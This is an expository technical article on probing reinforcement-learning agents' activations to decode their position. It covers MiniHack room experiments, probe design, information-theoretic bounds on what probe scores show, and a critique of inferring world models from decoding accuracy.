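# Decoding an agent's own position and map from its activations: what probe accuracy shows

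## Agents, activations and the question of where the agent is

Position decoding is a method for studying trained neural networks. A researcher takes an agent that has learned to move around an environment, records its network's activations (the outputs of the network's units) as it moves, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the agent's position from them. If the probe does well on cases held out from its training, the agent's position is in some sense recoverable from the network.

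How much can be inferred from successful decoding is open to dispute. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, counted a decoded floor plan among their evidence that navigation agents build maps, along with behavioural experiments. Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Probing for consciousness in machines*, used probe scores alone to infer from a decoded position that the agent had a model of the world, and treated such a model as one precondition of a basic form of consciousness.

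### An agent in a room

One agent that Immertreu and colleagues trained is simple enough to illustrate most of the ideas. It moves through a room of 15 by 15 squares in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small levels of the computer game NetHack. Each episode (one run from start to finish) begins with the agent on one random square and its goal, a staircase, on another. At every step the agent moves one square north, south, east or west. It gains 1 point for reaching the staircase and loses 0.001 for each step. An episode lasts at most 300 steps.

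These points are the rewards, and their sum over an episode is the return. An agent that finds the staircase in 20 steps ends with about 0.98, and one that wanders for all 300 ends with −0.3. Researchers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor γ of at most 1 for every step that precedes it, so the quantity to maximise is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The policy is the rule that turns inputs into moves, here a neural network that outputs a probability for each of the four moves. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that moves that turned out better than expected become more probable. The network never receives its row or column, and no reward depends on reporting them.

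The difficulty is that the network receives only the 3 by 3 block of squares centred on the agent. Of the room's 225 squares, 169 touch no wall, and from any of those the input is the same plain floor unless a staircase is in range. This is partial observability, meaning that one observation does not determine the state of the environment. As *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the best action then depends on the whole history of observations and actions, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, or equivalently on the belief $P(s_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of each possible state given that history. Computing the belief exactly takes too much computation in practice, so agents learn some summary of the history instead.

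A recurrent network keeps such a summary. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes recurrent networks as a common answer to partial observability. The agent in the room uses a type called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries two lists of 512 numbers from step to step, a hidden state and a cell state. Writing $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ for the two lists, the update at each step is

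$$(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{c}_t) = \mathrm{LSTM}(o_t, (\mathbf{h}_{t-1}, \mathbf{c}_{t-1})).$$

The network takes in the new observation and the old lists and outputs the new lists, and the policy computes its move from the new hidden state. Anything the network retains from earlier in the episode has to pass through those 1,024 numbers, so they are the natural place to look for the agent's position.

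### How position gets into the activations

Position can reach the activations by three routes, and the same probe score means something different for each.

An agent's designers may supply its position directly. The agents of Wijmans and colleagues are blind. Their only inputs are the goal's coordinates and, from a sensor called GPS+Compass, the agent's own location and heading relative to where it started. A probe that recovered the location from such an agent's activations would show little more than that the network had kept one of its inputs.

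The current observation may also reveal the agent's position. In their first experiment, Immertreu and colleagues used an agent without recurrent memory that received the entire map, including a symbol marking its own location. They conceded that the decoded position might come straight from this input. Smaller windows also reveal some of this information. When the agent in the room stands beside the west wall, the 3 by 3 block includes wall squares, which reveal its column but not its row. In a corner, the block reveals both. Immertreu and colleagues therefore dropped the outermost squares from the data for their later probes.

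Landmarks have the same effect in richer environments. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents in 3D mazes seen from a first-person view, then trained a linear decoder to identify which of 50 locations in a small maze the agent occupied. For an agent with no memory, the decoder was right 64.3% of the time. The maze never changed, so the network's weights could store what each place looked like, and the current view was often enough to identify the location. Adding an LSTM to the agent raised the decoder's accuracy to 88.6%.

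In the remaining case, which interests most researchers, the network works out the position from the past. Suppose the agent in the room has touched the west wall and then moved east five times. It is in column 6. If it then touches the north wall, its row can be worked out too. Tracking position by adding up one's own movements is called path integration, and by itself it gives only the displacement from the start. Because the starting square is random, the agent also needs a wall or some other anchor to work out its column. The network's only input here is the nine squares, with no record of the last move, and the policy picks moves partly by chance. The network can therefore count steps only as far as its moves are predictable or can be inferred from what it observes. Mirowski and colleagues gave their more elaborate agents the previous action and the current velocity as inputs, which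 makes tracking position easier.

How far back an agent's memory must reach depends on the environment. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) discusses environments in which the last few observations and actions fully determine the state. Its plausible example is the video games that DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning system, learned to play from its four most recent observations. In the room, the last few observations do not always determine the state. After a short walk across the middle, the last four blocks may all show bare floor, and the agent may have seen the informative wall fifty steps earlier.

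A recurrent network can carry such information in principle. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) constructs a linear recurrent filter whose error in decoding the environment's state vanishes when transitions are nearly deterministic, meaning that the same move from the same place almost always has the same result. The plain room meets that condition, but the rooms to which Immertreu and colleagues added hidden teleportation traps in other experiments do not. The theorem shows that a suitable memory exists, but only experiments can show whether training on reward finds one. Mirowski and colleagues saw something of the expected pattern in one of their agents. The decoder's uncertainty about the agent's location jumped each time the agent restarted at a new place, then fell as observations accumulated.

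### Position relative to what, and position without a map

A position is defined relative to a frame of reference. Allocentric coordinates are fixed to the environment, such as column 6, row 3. Egocentric coordinates are relative to the agent, such as a staircase being two squares ahead and one to the left. The agent's current position in egocentric coordinates is always zero, so egocentric decoding must target something else, such as where the goal is or where the agent was ten steps ago. A frame centered on the episode's starting point stays fixed as the agent moves and turns, but the same coordinates may refer to a different place in the next episode.

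The result can depend on the coordinate frame. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent agents to forage in arenas of 96 by 96 squares and fitted linear decoders to the recurrent state to predict the agent's past and future positions. The decoders beat chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future in coordinates relative to the starting point, but stayed at chance in coordinates relative to the agent's body. A researcher who had tried only body-relative coordinates would have reported that the network held no usable position information.

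Tracking one's position also differs from having a map. A clear example is the "Bug algorithms" of robotics, which Wijmans and colleagues used as a comparison. A Bug heads straight for its goal, follows any wall it hits until it gets past, and then heads for the goal again. It needs a location sensor but stores no layout. A version with an oracle that told it whether to turn left or right at each wall reached the goal in every test episode, though by roundabout paths. Ants also wander out in search of food and return by a nearly direct path, and researchers still disagree over whether insects form maps. Wijmans and colleagues use the word "map" only for a spatial representation of the environment that makes things like shortcuts possible.

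Probes can also decode an agent's position far better than its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on language model agents in grid mazes. A probe with a nonlinear hidden layer found between 72% and 100% of the squares that held the agent, depending on the size of the grid, and 83% to 99% of those that held the goal. It recovered the walls without much detail.

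### The probe

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of an image-recognition network and compared how well the classifiers did. The paper likened the probes to thermometers placed at many points. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + b)$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activations, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's adjustable weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To predict the agent's column in the room from the 512 numbers of the hidden state, $W$ needs 15 rows of 512 weights, one row for each candidate column. A second probe predicts the other coordinate. The agent's network stays frozen throughout, so training the probes does not change the activations. The practice is slightly older than the name. *Probing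 Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and other linguistic properties.

### Six claims that one score may have to carry

Suppose a probe identifies the agent's column correctly in 60% of held-out cases, where uniform random guessing would be right in about 7%. Belinkov observes that researchers have interpreted good scores in several ways, often using undefined terms such as "quality" or "usability". For an agent's position, these interpretations reduce to six claims. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a stronger claim does not always imply a weaker one. For example, an agent can use a position that is hard for a simple probe to read, or one that it received as an input and never had to learn.

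1. *The information is present.* This stays closest to the measurement, and a held-out score above a suitable baseline supports it. It is also a modest claim. Later stages of a network cannot contain more information about the position than its inputs did (the data processing inequality of information theory), so a superb score may only reflect an informative input. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports that a linear probe accounted for 99.8% of the variance in an agent's position. The probe read a network's encodings of individual frames, so the position must have been there in the frames.

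2. *It is easy to read out.* Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a lion, shown once as a photograph and once as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person in time. To test this claim a researcher compares probes of different power. For the language-model agents on grids of 11 by 11, the nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of the squares and the linear probe 39.1%, so much of what the stronger probe recovered was not available in linear form.

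3. *Training put it there.* The relevant comparison is the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights, and random networks can do surprisingly well. In Alain and Bengio's digit-recognition network, untrained layers were enough to cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. It also matters which part of the training did the work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had given their agents an extra training target, the prediction of their own position. When they removed it, decoding fell to chance, so in that environment training on reward alone had not produced a decodable position.

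4. *It is position, and not something that goes with it.* Immertreu and colleagues themselves write that success points to the feature "or something correlated to it". If the agent in the room tends to visit the west wall first and then sweep east, a unit that merely counts time steps will let a probe predict the column fairly well. Separating the two takes test data in which they come apart, for example visits to the same column at very different times.

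5. *The agent uses it.* The probe and the policy draw on the same activations independently, and the success of one implies nothing about the other. Belinkov counts this among the method's main limitations, and cites work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes recovered a property that could not have helped the network with its own task. Mirowski and colleagues met a related case in a maze with nearly identical arms. The agent whose position they could decode 87.8% of the time averaged a score of 203; another, at 68.5%, averaged 252. They suspected that the symmetry allowed one policy to serve opposite arms, so that the better agent had no need of its exact location. The direct test is an intervention: change the activations so that the decoded column moves from 6 to 10, and observe whether the agent's moves change to suit.

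6. *It belongs to a map or a model.* What counts as a "world model" or a "self model" is contested, but on any demanding reading the evidence has to extend beyond the agent's own coordinates, to where the walls and the goal lie or what a given move would lead to. Immertreu and colleagues pass from the first claim to this one in a single step: the activations contain the position, and "thus the agent developed a world model". An agent that did nothing more than count its steps from two walls could earn the same probe score, with two numbers in memory and no record of where anything else was.

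## How a position probe is trained and what its score can bound

A successful probe shows, at the least, that the activations contain information about position. Information theory provides a way to measure this information in bits, and the probe's errors on held-out data give a lower bound on the number of bits present. The size of this lower bound depends on how the researcher recorded the data, which kind of probe they trained, and how evenly the agent spread its time over the room.

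### Recording activations and positions

After the agent is trained, the researcher freezes its weights, runs it in its environment and records its activations $\mathbf{h}_t$ and its true coordinates $(x_t, y_t)$ from the simulator at every step. Immertreu and colleagues collected 230,000 such pairs from each trained agent, 200,000 for training probes and 30,000 for testing them. Episodes lasted at most 300 steps, so the pairs came from at least 767 episodes. Neighbouring steps in an episode are often nearly identical, so the data contain far fewer than 230,000 independent cases. Only splitting the data by episode keeps near-copies of the test cases out of the training data.

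The researcher also has to choose a policy to steer the agent during recording, because the score is an average over the recorded positions and histories. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) used random actions, each repeated between one and five times, in its 3D environments. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) used a hand-written policy that picked random destinations in a small simulated city and planned a path to each. Both papers' networks learned by predicting observations, so neither experiment needed a policy trained on reward. A reward-trained agent normally steers itself and favours its habitual routes, so the probe's score describes those routes and may not hold elsewhere in the room.

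The next choice is which layer to probe. An LSTM has at least a hidden state and a cell state, and Immertreu and colleagues trained separate probes on the two. Gregor and colleagues gave their probe $\mathbf{h}_t$ and $\tanh(\mathbf{c}_t)$ joined into one list, since the decoder needs access to everything the network carries forward. Some of their networks also had an external memory, a bank of stored vectors, and for these the probe also received the results of several reads from the bank.

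### Probes for columns and for coordinates

A linear probe for the agent's column treats each of the $K$ columns as a class. Written out, its softmax gives column $k$ the probability

$$q(k \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_j)},$$

where $\mathbf{w}_k$ holds one weight per activation and $b_k$ is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ recorded cases,

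$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 q(x_i \mid \mathbf{h}_i).$$

A case costs nothing if the probe gave the true column probability 1. It costs 1 bit at probability 1/2 and 3.46 bits at probability 1/11. (Most software uses natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.) Decoding accuracy is cruder, because it registers only whether the column with the highest probability was the true one:

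$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\arg\max_k q(k \mid \mathbf{h}_i) = x_i\right].$$

An MLP probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activations and the softmax. With one hidden layer, and with the constants left out for brevity as Hewitt and Liang (2019) do in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, it computes

$$q(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 \mathbf{h})\big),$$

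where $g$ replaces every negative number with zero. The nonlinear probes of Immertreu and colleagues had one more such layer. The extra capacity is considerable. On 512 activations and 15 columns a linear probe has 7,680 weights. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, the default size in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, has 527,000, more than the number of training cases in the NetHack study. Control tasks exist to measure how much a probe of that size can learn by itself.

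A regression probe predicts the coordinates as numbers. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, set out the linear version for the positions of objects described in text, and it carries over to an agent without change. Stack the activations of all cases in a matrix $A$ and the true coordinates in a matrix $Y$, then find

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2.$$

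The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in position that the predictions $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i$ account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \hat{\mathbf{p}}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \bar{\mathbf{p}} \rVert^2},$$

with $\mathbf{p}_i$ the true position and $\bar{\mathbf{p}}$ the average one. $R^2$ and accuracy can disagree badly. If an agent visits 11 columns equally often, the variance of its column is 10. A probe that always misses by exactly one column then has an $R^2$ of 0.9 and an accuracy of zero.

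Regression also handles ambiguity poorly. Guo and colleagues built an environment with two parallel hallways that look the same from inside, and started the agent in one of them at random. Their classifier correctly split its probability between the hallways until the agent neared the exit. A regression probe trained on squared error learns to predict the average, so it would have placed the agent between the hallways, where it never is. A classifier's full output can also show uncertainty shrinking over time. In a square gridworld where the agent observed only a 5 by 5 patch around itself, the classifier's probability at first covered much of the room. When the top wall came into view at step 32, the candidates narrowed to three neighbouring states. After about 20 more steps, only one remained.

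Many studies score the two coordinates separately, which gives a higher figure than scoring the full position. The highest accuracy in the NetHack-room study, 67.4%, is for single coordinates, so it does not show that the probes locate the agent two times in three. If errors on the two axes were independent, the probes would get both coordinates right in $0.674^2$, or about 45%, of cases. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 35% to 67%. It is probably above 45%, because an agent that has not yet met a wall has little information about either coordinate, so errors on the two are likely to occur together. Each coordinate has 11 possible values, because Immertreu and colleagues dropped the two outermost rows and columns on every side. Uniform guessing would therefore get both right only 1 time in 121, so even 45% is far above chance.

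Training the probe behind the 67.4% result ten times gave a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. That figure measures only how much the result varies between probes trained on the same agent. A newly trained agent might store its position quite differently.

### Why the gradient must stop at the activations

Neural networks learn by gradient descent: an algorithm computes how the loss would change with each weight and shifts the weights accordingly. The probe's loss depends on the probe's weights $\phi$ and, through the activations, on the agent's weights $\theta$ as well. By the chain rule,

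$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{h}} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}}{\partial \theta}.$$

Applying this second gradient would change the agent's network to make position easier to decode. The probe would then be an additional training objective, and its accuracy would show only that a network can learn to report position when trained to. Simmons-Edler and colleagues deliberately added such an objective.

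Freezing the agent prevents probe training from changing it. Researchers who want to follow decoding while the network is still learning can instead block the probe's gradient at $\mathbf{h}$ and update only $\phi$. Guo and colleagues trained their classifiers this way, and Gregor and colleagues also kept their decoders from influencing the agent.

### From loss to bits

The uncertainty about a column before anyone looks at the activations is its entropy,

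$$H(X) = -\sum_k p(k) \log_2 p(k),$$

where $p(k)$ is the share of steps the agent spends in column $k$. Eleven equally frequent columns give $\log_2 11$, or 3.46 bits. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid \mathbf{h})$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows the activations, and the difference between the two is the mutual information,

$$I(X; \mathbf{h}) = H(X) - H(X \mid \mathbf{h}).$$

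Nobody can compute $H(X \mid \mathbf{h})$ directly, because that would take the true probability of each column given each possible list of activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed how a probe gets around the problem. Their subject was grammatical labels, but the algebra is the same for columns. The probe's expected loss splits into two parts:

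$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(X \mid \mathbf{h})\right] = H(X \mid \mathbf{h}) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h}) \,\Vert\, q(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})\big)\right].$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss is therefore at least $H(X \mid \mathbf{h})$, and so

$$I(X; \mathbf{h}) \ge H(X) - L.$$

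Suppose an agent's memory always narrows its column down to two equally likely candidates out of 11. The best probe gives each candidate probability 1/2, so its loss is 1 bit and its accuracy is only 50%. A loss of 1 bit means the activations must contain at least 2.46 bits about the column.

The inequality holds only if $L$ is the loss on new data, because a large probe can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the training cases. $H(X)$ also has to describe the same distribution of positions as the test data, and the researcher has to estimate it from a finite sample. An overconfident probe can be accurate and still give a very weak bound. If a probe with 67.4% accuracy always put 99% probability on its top column and divided the rest evenly, its loss would be 3.26 bits and the guaranteed minimum would be only 0.2 bits.

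Subtracting one such bound from another does not give a bound on the difference in information. Pimentel and colleagues compared vectors from BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word. In theory, the BERT vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech. But for Basque, the estimated gain was −0.06 bits, because the probe on BERT was further from ideal than the probe on fastText. Subtracting an observation-only baseline from an agent's score can produce the same error.

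### From accuracy to bits

Papers on agents often report only accuracy. Fano's inequality turns it into a bound, and it follows from the one above. Take the probe's top guess and discard everything else it output. Build a new predictor that gives this guess probability $1-e$, where $e$ is the error rate, and spreads $e$ evenly over the other $K-1$ columns. The loss of this predictor depends on nothing but $e$ and $K$, so

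$$I(X;\mathbf{h}) \ge H(X) - \Big[-(1-e)\log_2(1-e) - e\log_2 e + e \log_2(K-1)\Big].$$

At 67.4% accuracy on 11 columns, $e$ is 0.326. The first two terms in the bracket add up to 0.91 bits and the last is 1.08, for a total of 1.99. If the agent visited all 11 columns equally often, the activations contain at least $3.46 - 1.99$, or about 1.5 bits of information about the column. That is a little more than is needed to identify which half of the room the agent is in. At 30% accuracy, which is more than three times uniform chance, the minimum is only about 0.25 bits.

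If the agent's visits are concentrated enough that $H(X)$ is 2 bits, the bound at 67.4% accuracy falls to zero. Suppose an agent spends 67.4% of its steps in one column and divides the rest evenly among the other ten. The entropy of its column is then 1.99 bits, and a probe that ignored the activations and always named the most visited column would be right 67.4% of the time. Comparing a probe's score with the occupancy baseline would reveal this, but Immertreu and colleagues compare with uniform chance, which would not.

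Fano's inequality gives the least information compatible with a given accuracy, and the real amount may be much larger. For the memory that leaves two candidates, the inequality gives 0.8 bits, while the loss gives 2.46 bits. Reporting the loss takes no extra work, since training the probe already requires it, and would make many published scores easier to interpret.

### What the agent's history allows

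The activations have an upper limit too. With the weights fixed, a recurrent network's state is a function of what has come in: the history $\eta_t$ of observations and, if the network receives them, past actions. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write this out by unrolling the network's update back to the first step. The data-processing inequality then gives

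$$I(X_t; \mathbf{h}_t) \le I(X_t; \eta_t).$$

The network's computation can discard or rearrange the position information in the agent's history, but it cannot add any. A high score therefore shows that the network has retained much of that information in a form the probe can read.

The limit also applies to accuracy. The best guess from the history is the most probable column under the belief, so on average no probe can be right more often than that column's probability. On the first step in the plain 15 by 15 room, with a 3 by 3 view of bare floor, the agent is equally likely to be in any of 13 columns, so no probe on any network could average better than one correct guess in 13. Immertreu and colleagues make the related suggestion that in rooms with teleportation traps, lower accuracy might still go with a more refined model.

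Anyone with access to the simulator could test that suggestion by computing the belief and comparing. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o'$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$ over states to

$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $T$ gives the probabilities of moves between states and $O$ those of observations. (For the room agent, which does not receive its own last move, the sum also has to average over the moves that its policy might have made.) Lambrechts and colleagues computed beliefs with this rule in small mazes, and approximated them with a cloud of sampled states in an environment with continuous positions. If a probe scores 40% where the belief allows 42%, the network has kept nearly everything. The same 40% means something else where the belief allows 95%.

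Pimentel and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion from the same inequality. If a network never maps two different inputs to the same activations, then the activations contain exactly as much information as the input, and probing cannot reveal anything about the network that was not already true of its input. They consider this condition mild for a language model. It is harder for a recurrent agent to meet, because an LSTM gates out part of its memory at every step and computers store numbers with finite precision (a limit Pimentel and colleagues set aside). Still, a network with random weights could satisfy the condition just as well as a trained one, so mutual information is a poor way to tell what an agent has learned.

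### Usable information

The trouble is that mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, but only the decrypted text is of any use to a reader without the key. Their remedy is to fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes, and to ask how well the best of them can do:

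$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid \mathbf{h}) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(X \mid \mathbf{h})\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{h} \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid \mathbf{h}).$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X)$ is the loss of the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ that ignores the activations. $\mathcal{V}$ must include such predictors, and the set of linear probes does because a probe's weights can all be zero. Subtracting the loss of the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ that can use the activations gives the $\mathcal{V}$-information, which is therefore never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals mutual information.

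Linear $\mathcal{V}$-information can be zero even when mutual information is not. Suppose two units in a network independently output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent is in the west half of the room when the outputs match and the east half when they differ. The two outputs together determine the half, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it. A linear probe can do no better than a 50–50 prediction, so the linear $\mathcal{V}$-information is zero. An MLP probe with one small hidden layer can recover the whole bit.

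Unlike mutual information, $\mathcal{V}$-information can grow through computation. A later layer that multiplied the outputs of the two units would let a linear probe read the agent's half of the room, without adding anything that was not in the earlier layer. Decryption makes the message readable in the same way, and Xu and colleagues view representation learning in general as doing this too. It therefore makes sense under this definition to compare probes across layers, or between the raw input and the memory, whereas under mutual information the later layer could never score higher.

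For softmax probes with a constant for each column, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(X)$ equals the ordinary entropy, and the quantities line up:

$$H(X) - L \;\le\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{h} \to X) \;\le\; I(X;\mathbf{h}) \;\le\; I(X;\eta).$$

The first gap comes from imperfect training of the probe, the second from the limits of the probe's family, and the last from information the network has discarded. For regression, Xu and colleagues prove that if $\mathcal{V}$ consists of linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, the $\mathcal{V}$-information is $R^2$ times the total variance of the target, so $R^2$ already measures the information a linear probe can use.

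In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to probes. They treat the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how a network encodes something, and they disagree with Pimentel and colleagues about the data-processing inequality, which they think shows that mutual information was never the right target. They also extended the definition so that it can measure what an agent's memory adds to its current observation. One probe receives the baseline $B$ alone, padded with zeros, and another receives $B$ together with the activations. The difference in their performance estimates $I_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{h} \to X \mid B)$.

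Subtracting the observation probe's score from the memory probe's score can miss information that only the memory holds. For example, a network might store the agent's column only when no wall is in view. If the agent spends most of its time along the walls, a probe on the memory alone might do worse than a probe on the raw observation, making the difference negative. Conditional probing, which measures what the memory adds to the observation, would still count what it adds in every case in the middle of the room. In Hewitt and colleagues' test on the language model ELMo, conditioning on the input layer halved the first layer's apparent advantage over the second in part-of-speech information, from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

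### When a low score means little

Every gap in the chain of inequalities makes the probe's score understate the information in the activations. A good held-out loss therefore proves that information is present, but no probe's poor score can rule it out.

Sometimes a probe scores low because it was not trained for long enough. Immertreu and colleagues trained theirs for 50 passes through the data and note that longer training might raise the scores. Too little data can also lower the score. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of $\mathcal{V}$-information from $N$ samples converge as $N$ grows, typically with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Their theorem assumes independent samples, which consecutive steps of an episode are not. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define a version of information that depends on how much data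 the probe has received. With few examples it can be negative, because a probe on a long list of activations can overfit and predict worse than one that ignores them. With unlimited data it approaches the $\mathcal{V}$-information. They recommend plotting the whole learning curve. If an agent's position score is still climbing at 200,000 examples, the score at that point understates what the activations make available.

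A probe may also score low because it reads the wrong part of the network. Gregor and colleagues decoded the layout of their simulated city less accurately from networks with a slot-based memory, which stores every past vector, than from networks with a memory that compresses the past. They doubted that the slot-based networks had less information, since storing every vector loses nothing, and thought it more likely that their probe had trouble extracting it.

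The agent's behaviour can partly check the probe's score. If the policy computes its moves from $\mathbf{h}$ and nothing else, the data-processing inequality applies again, so the moves cannot contain more information about position than the activations do. If an agent reliably turns south in column 6 and north in column 10, with identical views and after equally long walks, its activations must distinguish the two columns, even if the probe's score is low.

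A probe may also fail because the activations lack the information, which the task does not require. The best action often depends on only part of the agent's belief. In the plain NetHack room, an agent could walk to the north-west corner and then sweep the floor in strips, going east until a wall appears, three squares south, west until a wall appears, and so on. With a 3 by 3 view, it would find the staircase within about 100 steps, for a return of roughly 0.9 or more. The agent would have to remember which way it is heading and how many of the three southward steps it has taken, but it would not need to know its column. If a probe failed to find the column in mid-strip, the activations might well not contain it.

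Experiments suggest that training favors information about useful variables. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions and tracked the mutual information between the hidden states and the belief. During training, this mutual information rose for variables that mattered to the best policy and fell for the others. Networks that reached higher mutual information with the belief also earned higher returns. The researchers used a neural network to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information, so part of the trend might reflect how easy the information was to extract.

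Guo and colleagues found something similar without any reward. They placed two objects in a small room and trained networks to predict future observations. When the objects did nothing, a probe could decode an object's position only while the object was in view. In a second version, the objects were just as visible, but touching one sent the agent back to its starting point, which changed everything it observed next. The networks now retained the objects' positions after the agent had turned away, and for the best of the three training methods the probe's loss fell from 0.164 to 0.086.

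## Experiments that decode the agent's own position

Researchers have tried to decode position, or closely related geometry, from agents in grid rooms, 3D mazes, foraging arenas and simulated apartments. The scores range from about zero to nearly perfect. They correlate only loosely with the agents' skill, and several of the highest reflect what the designers gave the network as input or trained it to output.

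### The agents in the NetHack rooms

The study by Immertreu and colleagues covers ten pairings of an agent with a room, apparently with one trained agent for each. All the rooms measure 15 by 15 squares. The plain room has only a start and a goal. A second adds three monsters, and a third adds fifteen invisible teleportation traps. A trap becomes visible when the agent steps on it and is moved to a random free square. The fourth, the "ultimate" room, has both monsters and traps and is dark, so the agent sees only the 3 by 3 block around it. The agents trained until convergence with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy.

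Immertreu and colleagues ran three experiments, giving the agent less input each time. In the first, an agent without memory received the whole map and a 9 by 9 block centred on itself, and it could move diagonally as well as straight. In the second, they added the LSTM, allowed only the four straight moves and made a 5 by 5 block the only input. The third repeated this with a 3 by 3 block.

The researchers used small blocks to make the agent rely on its memory. With a 5 by 5 block, the agent still sees a wall when it stands in one of the two outermost rows or columns on any side, so they dropped those squares from the probes' data. That left 11 possible values for each coordinate, so guessing uniformly would be right 9.1% of the time. With the 3 by 3 block, they dropped only the outermost row or column on each side, which left 13 values and a chance accuracy of 7.7%. The first experiment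 kept all 15 values, for a chance accuracy of 6.7%.

The exclusion works as intended, because none of the remaining inputs shows a wall and the staircases are in new places each episode, so the current view gives almost no information about the agent's column. But the exclusion leaves in the easy cases just after a wall has gone out of view, since the agents still walked along the edges. An agent that left the west wall two steps ago needs very little memory to keep track of its column. Splitting the scores by time since a wall was last in view would separate these cases from longer tracking, but Immertreu and colleagues report only averages.

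### A map in the input and a score near chance

The agent's position should have been easiest to decode in the first experiment, because the map that the network receives shows the agent's symbol. A few lines of code could find that symbol every time, but the linear probes did much worse. In the dark ultimate room, they scored between 33.4% and 35.1% on the five convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters at every square), then 28.1% and 25.2% on the two 256-unit layers that follow. In the trap room, they scored at most 8.8% on any layer.

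The early layers probably kept the agent's position. NetHack's map has 21 rows of 79 squares, and 16 filters applied to each of those 1,659 squares give the 26,544 outputs that the paper lists for each of the first four layers, so these layers kept the map's full layout. If training left even one of the 16 filters responding differently to the agent's symbol than to bare floor, a good linear probe exists. For each column, it gives a positive weight to that filter's outputs in that column and zero weight to all other outputs.

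More likely, the probe failed to find the solution. At 15 columns it has about 398,000 weights for each coordinate but only 200,000 training cases, and the useful signal is in only a few of the 26,544 inputs. Immertreu and colleagues also trained these probes with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.00005, a twentieth of the rate they used for the later linear probes. Accuracy on the training data would show whether the probe had trained too little, which would make it low, or had memorised its cases, which would make it high.

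The 8.8% accuracy may not even reflect the activations. Uniform chance is too low a baseline for an agent that walks between random squares, because the middle of the room lies between most pairs of them. The middle column lies between a random start and a random goal, or contains one of them, 56% of the time, compared with 13% for an edge column. An agent that took shortest paths with diagonal moves would spend about 9% of its steps in the middle column, and teleportation would only restart the walk from another random square. A probe that ignored the activations and always named the middle column would then score about as well as the one in the trap room.

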